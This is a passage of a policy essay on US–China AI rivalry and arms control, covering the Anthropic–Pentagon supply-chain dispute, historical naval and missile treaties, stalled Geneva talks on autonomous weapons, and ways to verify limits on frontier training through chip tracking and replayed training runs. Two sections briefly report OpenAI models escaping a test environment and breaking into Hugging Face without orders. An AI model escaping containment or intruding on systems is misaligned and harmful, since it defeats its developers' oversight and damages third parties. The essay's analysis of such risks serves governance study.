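Hegseth gave Amodei until 27 February to accept, and Anthropic refused the day before. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes that label as historically reserved for foreign adversaries. In early March the Pentagon ordered that Anthropic's products be removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

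Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI supported their competitor in a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own companies to refuse the same two uses. They wrote that the government was trying to make each company afraid that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This describes a trust dilemma among the companies.

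The companies didn't hold out together. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within about a day of the deadline. Altman said the contract reflected both of Anthropic's concerns, but the Pentagon now had another supplier.

The Pentagon refused Anthropic's terms even though it evidently depended on the company enough to need months to replace it. Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems", and the Pentagon kept using it during the bombing campaign in Iran, according to Washington Post reporting in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Shortly before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.

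Two courts have since disagreed about how far the government can go. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her as saying that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but the broader measures were "illegal and baseless". A month later an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a different law. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary.

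National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the ruling could turn a tool meant for hostile suppliers into one used against any American company whose restrictions get in the military's way. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed that request in November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

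Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can still buy from another supplier. The dispute was also about two uses of AI, not whether the United States should arm with it. In Richardson's terms, the refusal raised the cost of arming slightly for a few months. It may have a larger effect on other companies, which have seen that refusing can hurt a company.

### Travel, visas and joint papers

Governments can also keep researchers in different countries apart. In 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly advised against travel to the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, an AI company Meta was buying, from leaving the country while officials reviewed the sale.

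Since 2020 the United States has restricted entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military, and it revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first few months. In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in sensitive fields, though Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. That year the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, added a second site in Mexico City, partly because many researchers had trouble getting American visas.

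Researchers have been able to resist restrictions that came from a conference. In March 2026 NeurIPS announced that it would not accept papers from institutions under a wide range of American sanctions. The China Association for Science and Technology, an official body, said it would stop paying for Chinese scientists to attend. The organisers apologised within days and narrowed the rule. They had a strong reason to give way because the conference would have been much smaller without Chinese papers, whereas a government loses far less by refusing a visa.

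Chinese and American researchers still write many papers together. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI papers with authors in both countries roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, although it grew by only 2.1 per cent in 2021. Wired counted 134 such papers among the 4,497 at NeurIPS in 2024 (3.0 per cent) and 141 among 5,290 in 2025 (2.7 per cent), so the share fell only slightly.

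Joint papers don't prevent military rivalry, since both countries' armed forces made ambitious plans for AI during the years when co-authorship was growing fastest. Most of these papers are about making AI work better, and either military might use the results. Joint work may still encourage restraint indirectly, because scientists who have worked with a foreign colleague can ask that colleague about a strange report from the other country, although co-authorship figures don't measure how often this happens.

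### Can anyone trace a government's decision to researchers?

A government that acts after researchers warn it may be acting for other reasons. The July 2026 statement, for instance, came out soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If officials became more cautious that summer, they may have been reacting to the break-in rather than the statement.

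The evidence is better for some decisions than for others.

| Decision | Who made it | Link to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Project Maven, 2018 | Google | Strong: employees demanded it, and managers announced it to them |
| Delaying a new model, September 2026 | OpenAI | Strong: the company gave its researchers' safety concerns as the reason |
| A law on frontier AI safety, 2025 | California | Strong: the governor credited a report he had commissioned from experts |
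| Calling the Bletchley summit, 2023 | Britain | Fairly strong: the prime minister responded publicly to a warning about extinction a week before he announced it |
| Opening a channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | The United States and China | Weak: it followed the appeals, but the president said he had not wanted to do anything |

The link between researchers' advice and government decisions gets weaker as those decisions get closer to the military rivalry. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A politician had asked for advice from an expert group, whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and said he used its report. This shows that researchers can shape a law when a politician seeks their advice, but the law does not limit what the Pentagon can do. There is no public evidence that either Washington or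 Beijing has given up a military use of AI because researchers asked.

Documents written before a decision would most easily prove that scientists had influenced a great power. A memorandum might show that officials leaned one way, heard an argument from scientists and then changed their minds. It would also help if a government's proposal shared an unusual detail with an earlier one from scientists, as when Khrushchev offered Kennedy the sealed seismic stations that scientists had suggested at a Pugwash meeting. If a future agreement between the United States and China repeated the Beijing red lines almost word for word, the drafts could show who had put them in.

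Such papers may already exist. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher from Xi'an, lectured the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. State media reported what Xi Jinping said, but not what Zheng had told him.

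## How earlier arms races between states were limited

Governments have limited arms races by treaty several times, and other races have ended because one side could not keep up. The treaties held best when each government could see for itself what the other was building and when proving compliance revealed little else, both of which are hard to achieve with AI.

### The naval race that Germany lost

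Germany passed navy laws in 1898 and 1900 that committed it to a large battle fleet. 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) explains that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the fleet, wanted two German capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones. He reasoned that Britain would not risk a battle with such a fleet and would have to accept Germany as an equal.

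Britain settled its quarrels with France and Russia instead, and built faster. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten heavy guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and which made every existing battleship second-rate. Britain had the most old battleships, so this narrowed its lead over Germany. In 1909 British ministers, who feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding, argued over whether to order four more such ships or six, and ended up ordering eight. By 1914, according to 1914-1918-Online, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26, four fewer than Tirpitz's ratio required.

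In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a naval agreement. Britain wanted Germany to build many fewer warships, while Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, which would have left France exposed. The talks failed even though each side could count the other's ships fairly well, so better inspection would not have saved the negotiations.

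The naval race between Britain and Germany wound down without a treaty. Germany put more of its money into its army because Russia and France were growing stronger on land, and in 1913 Tirpitz said that he could accept ten German ships for every sixteen British ones.

An AI race is less likely to end this way. Germany had to pay the full price of every battleship, whereas an AI developer that falls behind can copy much of what the leader has done. Advanced chips are the main exception, since a country that cannot make or buy enough of them may have to drop back.

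### Whether arms races lead to war

The First World War began with a crisis in the Balkans, soon after Germany had slowed its naval buildup. The naval race had helped turn Britain against Germany, but it is a poor example of an arms race that led directly to war. Political scientists have studied many cases to look for a pattern between arms races and war.

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, he multiplied the growth rates of the two sides' military spending and treated a high result as an arms race.

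| Before the dispute | Disputes | Became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 28 | 23 (82%) |
| No arms race | 71 | 3 (4%) |

Critics objected that he had counted each world war as many separate wars between pairs of states. Multiplying the two sides' growth rates can also make one country's build-up look like a race, since growth of 20 per cent on one side and 5 per cent on the other gives the same product as 10 per cent on each.

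In a reply, *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) changed the coding and the index and found hardly any connection between arms races and war. Only 25 per cent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 per cent of the wars had no arms race before them.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tried several measures and sets of disputes and found a link between arms races and war in all of them. In one comparison, 14 of 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26 per cent), against 17 of 204 others (8 per cent). She also found that many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that were at war within five years.

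The link between arms races and war may not be causal. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked researchers to test whether it was direct, indirect or spurious. Two states that both claim a province may arm because they expect to fight over it, and a treaty on weapons would not settle that dispute. On Sample's figures, an arms race is a serious warning sign, but most disputes that follow one still end without war. Limiting the weapons would probably prevent fewer wars than the percentages suggest.

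### Counting battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began another round of battleship building. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they and two smaller naval powers agreed to stop.

| Country | Share | Capital ships allowed (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 5 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 3 | 315,000 |
| France | 1.75 | 175,000 |
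| Italy | 1.75 | 175,000 |

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Japan's negotiators wanted 70 per cent of American strength, but American codebreakers were reading their telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60. Japan accepted 60 per cent, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. Japan could then defend its home waters without an equal fleet, because an American fleet would have to cross an ocean and fight far from a strong base.

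The treaty had no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, explain that a battleship's large guns, heavy armour and powerful engines set it apart from any merchant ship, and that shipyards built it differently. Intelligence services could therefore check compliance from outside. They could count ships more accurately than they could estimate their weight, and several countries built cruisers well over the agreed weight.

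The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but did not limit how many a country could have. This became the main loophole, and navies built cruisers up to that size. Negotiators in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a total, mainly because Britain and the United States wanted different kinds of cruiser. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 finally limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. A cap on the computing power used to train AI models could similarly push developers towards better training methods or towards using more computing power after training.

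Many Japanese naval officers had resented the lower ratio from the start, and they gained influence as the armed forces came to dominate Japanese politics. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the old weight limit. The treaty had held back battleship building for well over a decade, but it depended on its members' willingness to be bound by it.

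### Nuclear weapons before and after the silos

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its delegate to a United Nations commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and could send inspectors into any country. The Security Council would punish violators, and no country could use its veto to protect itself. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

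The Soviet Union instead wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any system of control. It also insisted on keeping its veto and objected to such intrusive inspection. That December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and in practice the plan had failed.

In early talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on controlling atomic weapons, whichever country acted first would have taken most of the risk. If the Soviet Union had let inspectors in first, it would have shown possible targets to the only country with atomic bombs. If the United States had disarmed first, it would have had no way to know whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, which it was. The same problem could arise if the United States wanted to inspect Chinese data centres before selling China more chips, and China wanted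 the chips first. The comparison is imperfect because both countries already have advanced AI, so neither would be giving up a monopoly.

The superpowers tried again in 1964 with talks on freezing their numbers of long-range missiles. American satellites had found the main Soviet space facilities by then, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for spacecraft and for missiles. The Americans asked for inspections to tell the two apart, but the Soviet Union refused.

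Within a few years both countries were putting missiles in hardened underground silos, where they could better survive an attack, while space rockets grew larger and still stood on open launch pads. Each country could therefore use satellites to count the other's missile launchers without confusing them with civilian ones, though neither had done this to help arms control. In the talks that followed, the United States stopped demanding inspections.

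In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The ABM Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors apiece. The other agreement froze land-based long-range missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, with separate limits for submarines. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its weapons from them. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and six years later the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the ABM Treaty.

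Vaynman and Volpe give the silos more credit than improvements in satellites. But in 1964 the United States also had several times as many missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up. Vaynman and Volpe accept that parity made a deal more attractive, but argue that it can't explain how it became possible to tell the rockets apart.

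In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a second SALT agreement on missiles, while their talks on banning anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The same governments were conducting both negotiations at the same time, so the different outcomes probably had much to do with the technology.

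The 1972 agreement also left a loophole like the one for cruisers. It limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile.

### Why chemical weapons have inspectors and biological weapons do not

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly continued its biological weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft plan for inspections, arguing that they would fail to catch cheats and put the secrets of its companies and biological defence programme at risk.

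Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, governments must declare their stocks, destroy them and let international inspectors into military sites and commercial chemical plants. Companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets, but they also had reason to want their countries to join. Vaynman and Volpe report in an essay for Perry World House that the American chemical industry stood to lose up to $600 million a year if the treaty shut it out of regulated markets. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. The inspections have not caught every violation, since Syria joined in 2013 and used chemical weapons again afterwards.

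### Two scales for judging a technology

Vaynman and Volpe explain such differences with two scales, which they apply to 24 weapon technologies.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions are developed differently, where they are located, and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. When distinguishability is low, a government needs close inspection to detect cheating.

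Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many others, or about valuable commercial products.

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for widespread technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Governments need intrusive inspections to verify limits on these technologies, but allowing such inspections is too risky.

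| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian? | Widely used? | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes | Yes, counting all kinds of ship | Limits, with no inspectors |
| Long-range missiles before 1970 | No | No | Nothing |
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | No | Limits, at first with no inspectors |
| Nuclear technology | No | No | A ban on new nuclear states, with inspectors |
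| Chemical weapons | No | By industry, but not by armed forces | A ban, with inspectors |
| Biological weapons since 1953 | No | By industry, but not by armed forces | A ban, with no inspectors |
| Space weapons since 1970 | No | Yes | Nothing new |
| AI | No | Yes, and increasingly | Nothing so far |

Missile defences belong in the same category as battleships, if they count as what Vaynman and Volpe call strategic air defence. The nuclear inspections in the table are a poor precedent for the United States and China inspecting each other, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required them only of countries without nuclear weapons. The failure of Baruch's plan partly fits the scales, because nuclear technology needs close inspection. But the scales also suggest that states should have been able to tolerate such inspection, so the quarrel over who would move first probably mattered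 more.

The chemical and biological weapons conventions are harder to explain. The two kinds of weapons have the same scores, yet only the chemical convention has inspectors, and Vaynman and Volpe put only biological weapons in the dead zone. This may be partly because an army needs tons of nerve gas, which it has to make and store somewhere, but could grow a large stock of a germ from a small sample. The end of the Cold War also made governments more willing to accept inspectors in 1993 than in 1972.

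AI resembles both chemical and biological weapons. Training a frontier model takes a very large installation, as making nerve gas in bulk does, but a finished model is a file that somebody could copy and hide, like a sample of a germ. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of catching a forbidden model during training than afterwards.

### Where AI fits, and where it does not

Vaynman and Volpe put AI firmly in the dead zone. An inspector might have to see a drone's code and training data to tell whether its software was for delivering parcels or directing an attack, and seeing them could also reveal secrets about other weapons or products. In the Perry World House essay, they add that AI could move older weapons into the dead zone too. A cargo ship that steers itself could carry missiles without needing crew quarters, so a future naval treaty might be harder to check than the 1922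 treaty.

Their evidence about AI is less direct than their evidence about missiles. Their study excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity or computer chips, and they describe AI as mainly that kind of technology. They also have only five examples in the dead zone, one of which produced a treaty, though a weak one.

A technology's position on these scales can also change. Missiles became easy to distinguish because of where governments put them, and governments could make military AI recognisable too, for example by running it on separate hardware. But each country had a selfish reason to put its missiles in silos, which made them safer from attack, whereas an army that made its AI recognisable would mainly be helping its rivals to monitor it.

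It also matters how much damage a single violation could do. If the Soviet Union had hidden 20 extra launchers in 1972, its land-based force would have grown by little more than 1 per cent, and the United States could still have retaliated. A treaty on superintelligence would have no such margin if one hidden project could give its owner a decisive advantage. It would then be closer to Baruch's plan, under which a few secret bombs would have mattered enormously because no others would have existed.

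None of the weapons in these earlier arms races could act against its owner's wishes. The nearest parallel to AI escaping human control is a germ escaping from a laboratory, as anthrax did at Sverdlovsk. The risk that AI might escape gives a government a reason to keep a treaty limiting it. Japan had no such reason to keep its naval treaty in 1936, because its battleships sailed only when ordered to.

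It also makes a treaty harder to keep, because a government can honour every promise and still find that a company's AI has done something the treaty forbids. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI ordering them to. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, the Chinese government would have had trouble telling whether it was an accident or an attack.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments should restrict what states do with AI rather than what AI they have, because others can often see the effects of an action without inspecting anything. They accept that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a port, which the owner can repair, but a superintelligence that escaped human control might leave nobody able to respond.

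## Agreements between governments and how they could be checked

Only governments can end a military rivalry. They command the armed forces, and nobody else can open a secret site to foreign inspectors or prosecute a company that breaks an agreed limit. Those who think governments could do this by agreement point to the missile limits of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted without trusting each other. The United States and China could give up trying to build superintelligence and still compete over chips, drones and cars. Katzke and Futerman noted in 2024 that the dominant view in Washington favoured a general technological lead over China, which a country can pursue without trying to build superintelligence.

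Talks on military AI began long before talks on limiting frontier models. Limits on frontier models might still be easier to check, because training one takes a data center full of chips, while a weapon's software fits on a memory card.

### The talks in Geneva

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The last weapon they banned outright was the blinding laser, in 1995.

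By 2026 most governments wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a call for negotiations, which 163 states supported, according to the Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The convention's members met in November for a review conference. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

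*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank during the week. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

| Stage | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
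| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. The conference had already lost several formal meetings because of Russia's procedural objections, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The article names the United States and Israel as other opponents of binding rules.

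Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold blames both Washington and Moscow, while diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had stalled in bad faith and the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept. The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, which relayed the Guardian's report, adds that the United States had suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate. Both accounts could be right, since a government that doesn't want binding rules can still support a weak text.

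RBC-Ukraine reports that at a meeting in September, American and Russian delegates had also spent about 15 hours amending a draft and had removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Such a check would slow a weapon down in combat, so the two countries probably object to more than the legal form of an agreement.

China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or said they might, but the ban it wanted was narrow. In 2018 it described the weapons to be banned by five features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could expand its own abilities beyond what people expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, and banning it would leave China free to build almost anything else.

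A group of government experts now has until 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open". Russia and the United States will still be able to block it in 2028.

Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it somewhere else. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says treaties can take as little as 15 months. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the great powers might restrain many smaller armies but would do little about the rivalry between the largest ones.

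### Principles without inspectors

Governments have found it easier to endorse principles. In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by late 2024. These countries promised to test military AI, train the people who use it, review whether it is legal, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China and Russia did not join. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that line before other countries endorsed it in November 2023.

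Great-power support for a separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has declined. The United States and China both endorsed the 2023 summit's call to action. In 2024 the United States endorsed a "blueprint for action" and China did not. In February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain, neither signed the joint declaration, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*.

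The non-binding declaration at A Coruña had 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Some delegates blamed tension between the United States and its European allies for the low number of signatures. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies than before.

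The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits, but not if their adversaries had none. This explains why a government might reject a ban on a useful weapon better than why it would reject a non-binding promise to test its weapons, since tested weapons usually work better. The United States and China may have been more worried about what such promises would lead to than about the promises themselves.

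The clearest commitment on AI that the United States and China have made together covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control that decision, but they did not define control. An AI system could detect an apparent attack, choose the targets for retaliation and give a president three minutes to approve the strike, and both governments could still claim to be keeping the commitment.

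Neither country will let the other inspect its nuclear command system, so this promise depends on self-interest. Self-interest may be enough for the United States and China, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues doubt it would be enough for every nuclear power. They cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. By most accounts, though, the Soviet system left the last step to officers in a bunker, so it might have satisfied the Lima statement.

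American diplomats in Geneva said Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons at an Asia-Pacific summit, RBC-Ukraine reports, but the United States still did not support a binding treaty.

### Why a weapon's software is hard to inspect

If a treaty required a person to approve every target, an inspector would struggle to tell from a drone's hardware whether it complied. The drone needs a camera, a processor, a radio and an explosive charge whether or not a person approves its targets, because software may have to steer it for the last few hundred metres if the enemy jams the radio. The difference between a legal and an illegal drone could be a single setting. Its owner could show the inspector a drone that waits for approval, then send new software to the whole fleet the next day. Missile silos are easier to check, because digging them takes months and satellites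 can watch the work.

Reading the drone's code would not tell the inspector much either. Programs learn to recognise objects from examples, and they store what they learn as millions of numbers that nobody can simply read. To find out what the drone would attack, she would have to test it on thousands of scenes. Those tests would also show her how to fool it, so its owner would not let her run them. Even if she could run them, she would still have to confirm that all the other drones carried the same software.

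Investigating attacks afterwards might be easier. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, proposed that armed forces keep a sealed record of each use of such weapons, including the order a person gave. They would keep the record secret but give an international body a short code calculated from it. If somebody later questioned an attack, the armed forces would produce the record and the body would recalculate the code. Even a small change to the record would change the code, so the body could tell if the record had been altered.

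This would help settle a dispute about one suspicious attack. But an army could leave an attack out of its records, or record an order from an operator who had approved 80 targets in an hour without looking at any of them.

Vaynman and Volpe would rather change the weapons so that military AI is recognisable. In the Perry World House volume on AGI, they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to enforce standards for this, which might require watermarks that outsiders can verify or separate hardware for military systems. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for compliant systems and keep other systems out of their markets. Armies have less reason to cooperate, so the cartel would probably have to start with systems they want others to recognise, such as an unarmed patrol boat that an enemy might otherwise sink.

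### What governments might forbid in frontier AI

The cartel would leave companies free to train models of any size, but two other proposals would limit the development of frontier AI itself.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft international agreement in November 2025. MIRI, a Californian non-profit, expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Owners of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to register them and keep them where inspectors could visit. The agreement would also ban research that made dangerous models cheaper to train.

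The limit of 16 chips is more reasonable than it looks. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Inspectors could safely ignore someone with a few chips, provided that they weren't connected to many others elsewhere.

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a much milder plan. The United States would announce in advance a threshold for when it would consider AI to be dangerously speeding up its own development. When AI reached that threshold, the United States would pause development for about a month and host a global convention to draft treaties on what should happen next.

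| Proposal | What it forbids | Who joins | How members enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | The United States and China first, then others | Chip tracking and inspections, then sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| MacAskill's convention | American AI development for about a month | The United States, which invites everyone else | The treaties would decide |
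| AI cartel | Military AI that looks like civilian AI | Leading states and companies | Access to markets and government contracts |

MIRI's draft would require the most by far. It would limit training to 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law on frontier AI, so the largest AI companies would have to give up the work their investors are funding. Whether a government should want such a halt depends largely on how it values today's balance of power. MIRI accepts that the political will for a halt does not exist yet.

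A single government could start MacAskill's plan, and the United States would lose little of its lead by pausing for a month. But a month is very little time to write a treaty. The 1972 missile agreements took two and a half years, even though only two governments were negotiating. The convention would have a better chance if diplomats had drafted most of the text before the pause began.

One objection to a long halt is that it would prolong the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when each state has to guess what its rivals can do. In the Perry World House volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that this period is the most dangerous and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in the same volume that speed is itself a danger because it makes companies cut corners on safety and security. He also wants standards and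 verification. If inspectors could show each government what the other had, a halt would involve much less guessing, so Kreps's argument is strongest against a halt that nobody can check.

### Following the chips

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues conclude that states could verify many agreements on AI without speculative technological advances. Verifying agreements on large-scale AI development would first take serious preparation. No single method would be enough, so inspectors would combine several.

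Checks on an agreement could begin at the factories that make AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory that goes with them. Factories could give each chip a number, and its owner would report when it was sold, moved or broken. China's own chip factories would have to take part, and both the United States and China would have to declare the millions of chips they already have.

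Inspectors would then visit data centres and check that each chip in a random sample was in its registered location. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 29,000 of them. If inspectors look for 100 chips at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the country has moved only 1,100, they need to look for about 2,700 for the same chance, which is still manageable. Some chips will be missing because of clerical mistakes, so a missing chip would be a reason to ask questions rather than proof of cheating. These checks also would not reveal chips that were never registered.

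A data centre's power use is harder to disguise. Meters on its supply show how hard its chips are working, and satellites can detect the heat from its cooling equipment. Power use usually rises and falls with the time of day when a data centre is serving customers, but tends to stay steady for weeks during a large training run. However, a meter cannot show what the chips are calculating, and an owner could run useless work at night to make the two patterns look alike.

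So owners would also have to declare what their chips were doing. A company might report that in March it used half its capacity to answer customers, 40 per cent to train a particular model and 10 per cent for experiments. Inspectors would compare the report with the power records and with the data traffic between chips, which is much heavier during training.

To find out whether a declared run was real, they could repeat parts of it. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, worked out a scheme of this kind in 2023. During training a model's internal numbers, or weights, change a little at each step. The developer would save the weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. Inspectors would pick an interval, start from the weights at its beginning, run the same data through and see whether they got the weights at its end. (They would have to allow for tiny differences,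 because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different machines.)

Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 intervals and fakes a tenth of them to hide other work. Inspectors who repeat 30 randomly chosen intervals have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one fake. This would take 3 per cent of the original run's computing. For a run on 29,000 chips, inspectors would need about 870 chips of their own for the same length of time, in a building that both governments trusted.

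Inspectors can catch a false declaration by repeating intervals of a training run, but this method can't detect a run that nobody declared. To find those, they would depend partly on informants. Training a frontier model takes a large team, and an agreement could protect and reward anyone who reported a secret run. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. But the Soviet biological weapons programme had been running for well over a decade before a defector revealed its size, and a similar delay would be much too long for AI.

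### How small a forbidden run could get

All these methods work better on big projects. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10^26 operations. One chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would take about 8,000 years to finish such a run, so a developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site draws about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Anyone who built such a site in secret would have to hide the chips, the power line and the heat. But the same result takes less computing every year, so the projects that achieve it can be smaller and harder to check.

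Suppose better methods make training three times as efficient each year, which is close to the research group Epoch AI's estimate for language models.

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed for the same model | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 14 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
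| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1.5 megawatts |

After three years, the forbidden model takes about 1,100 chips, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse. A cheat willing to wait a year for the result would need fewer than 300.

The best place to hide a run might then be a data centre that everyone knows about. A run on 1,100 chips would use about 0.2 per cent of the capacity of a data centre with 500,000, and few companies track their own computing that accurately. The agreement would need automatic records from every chip, not just a monthly report.

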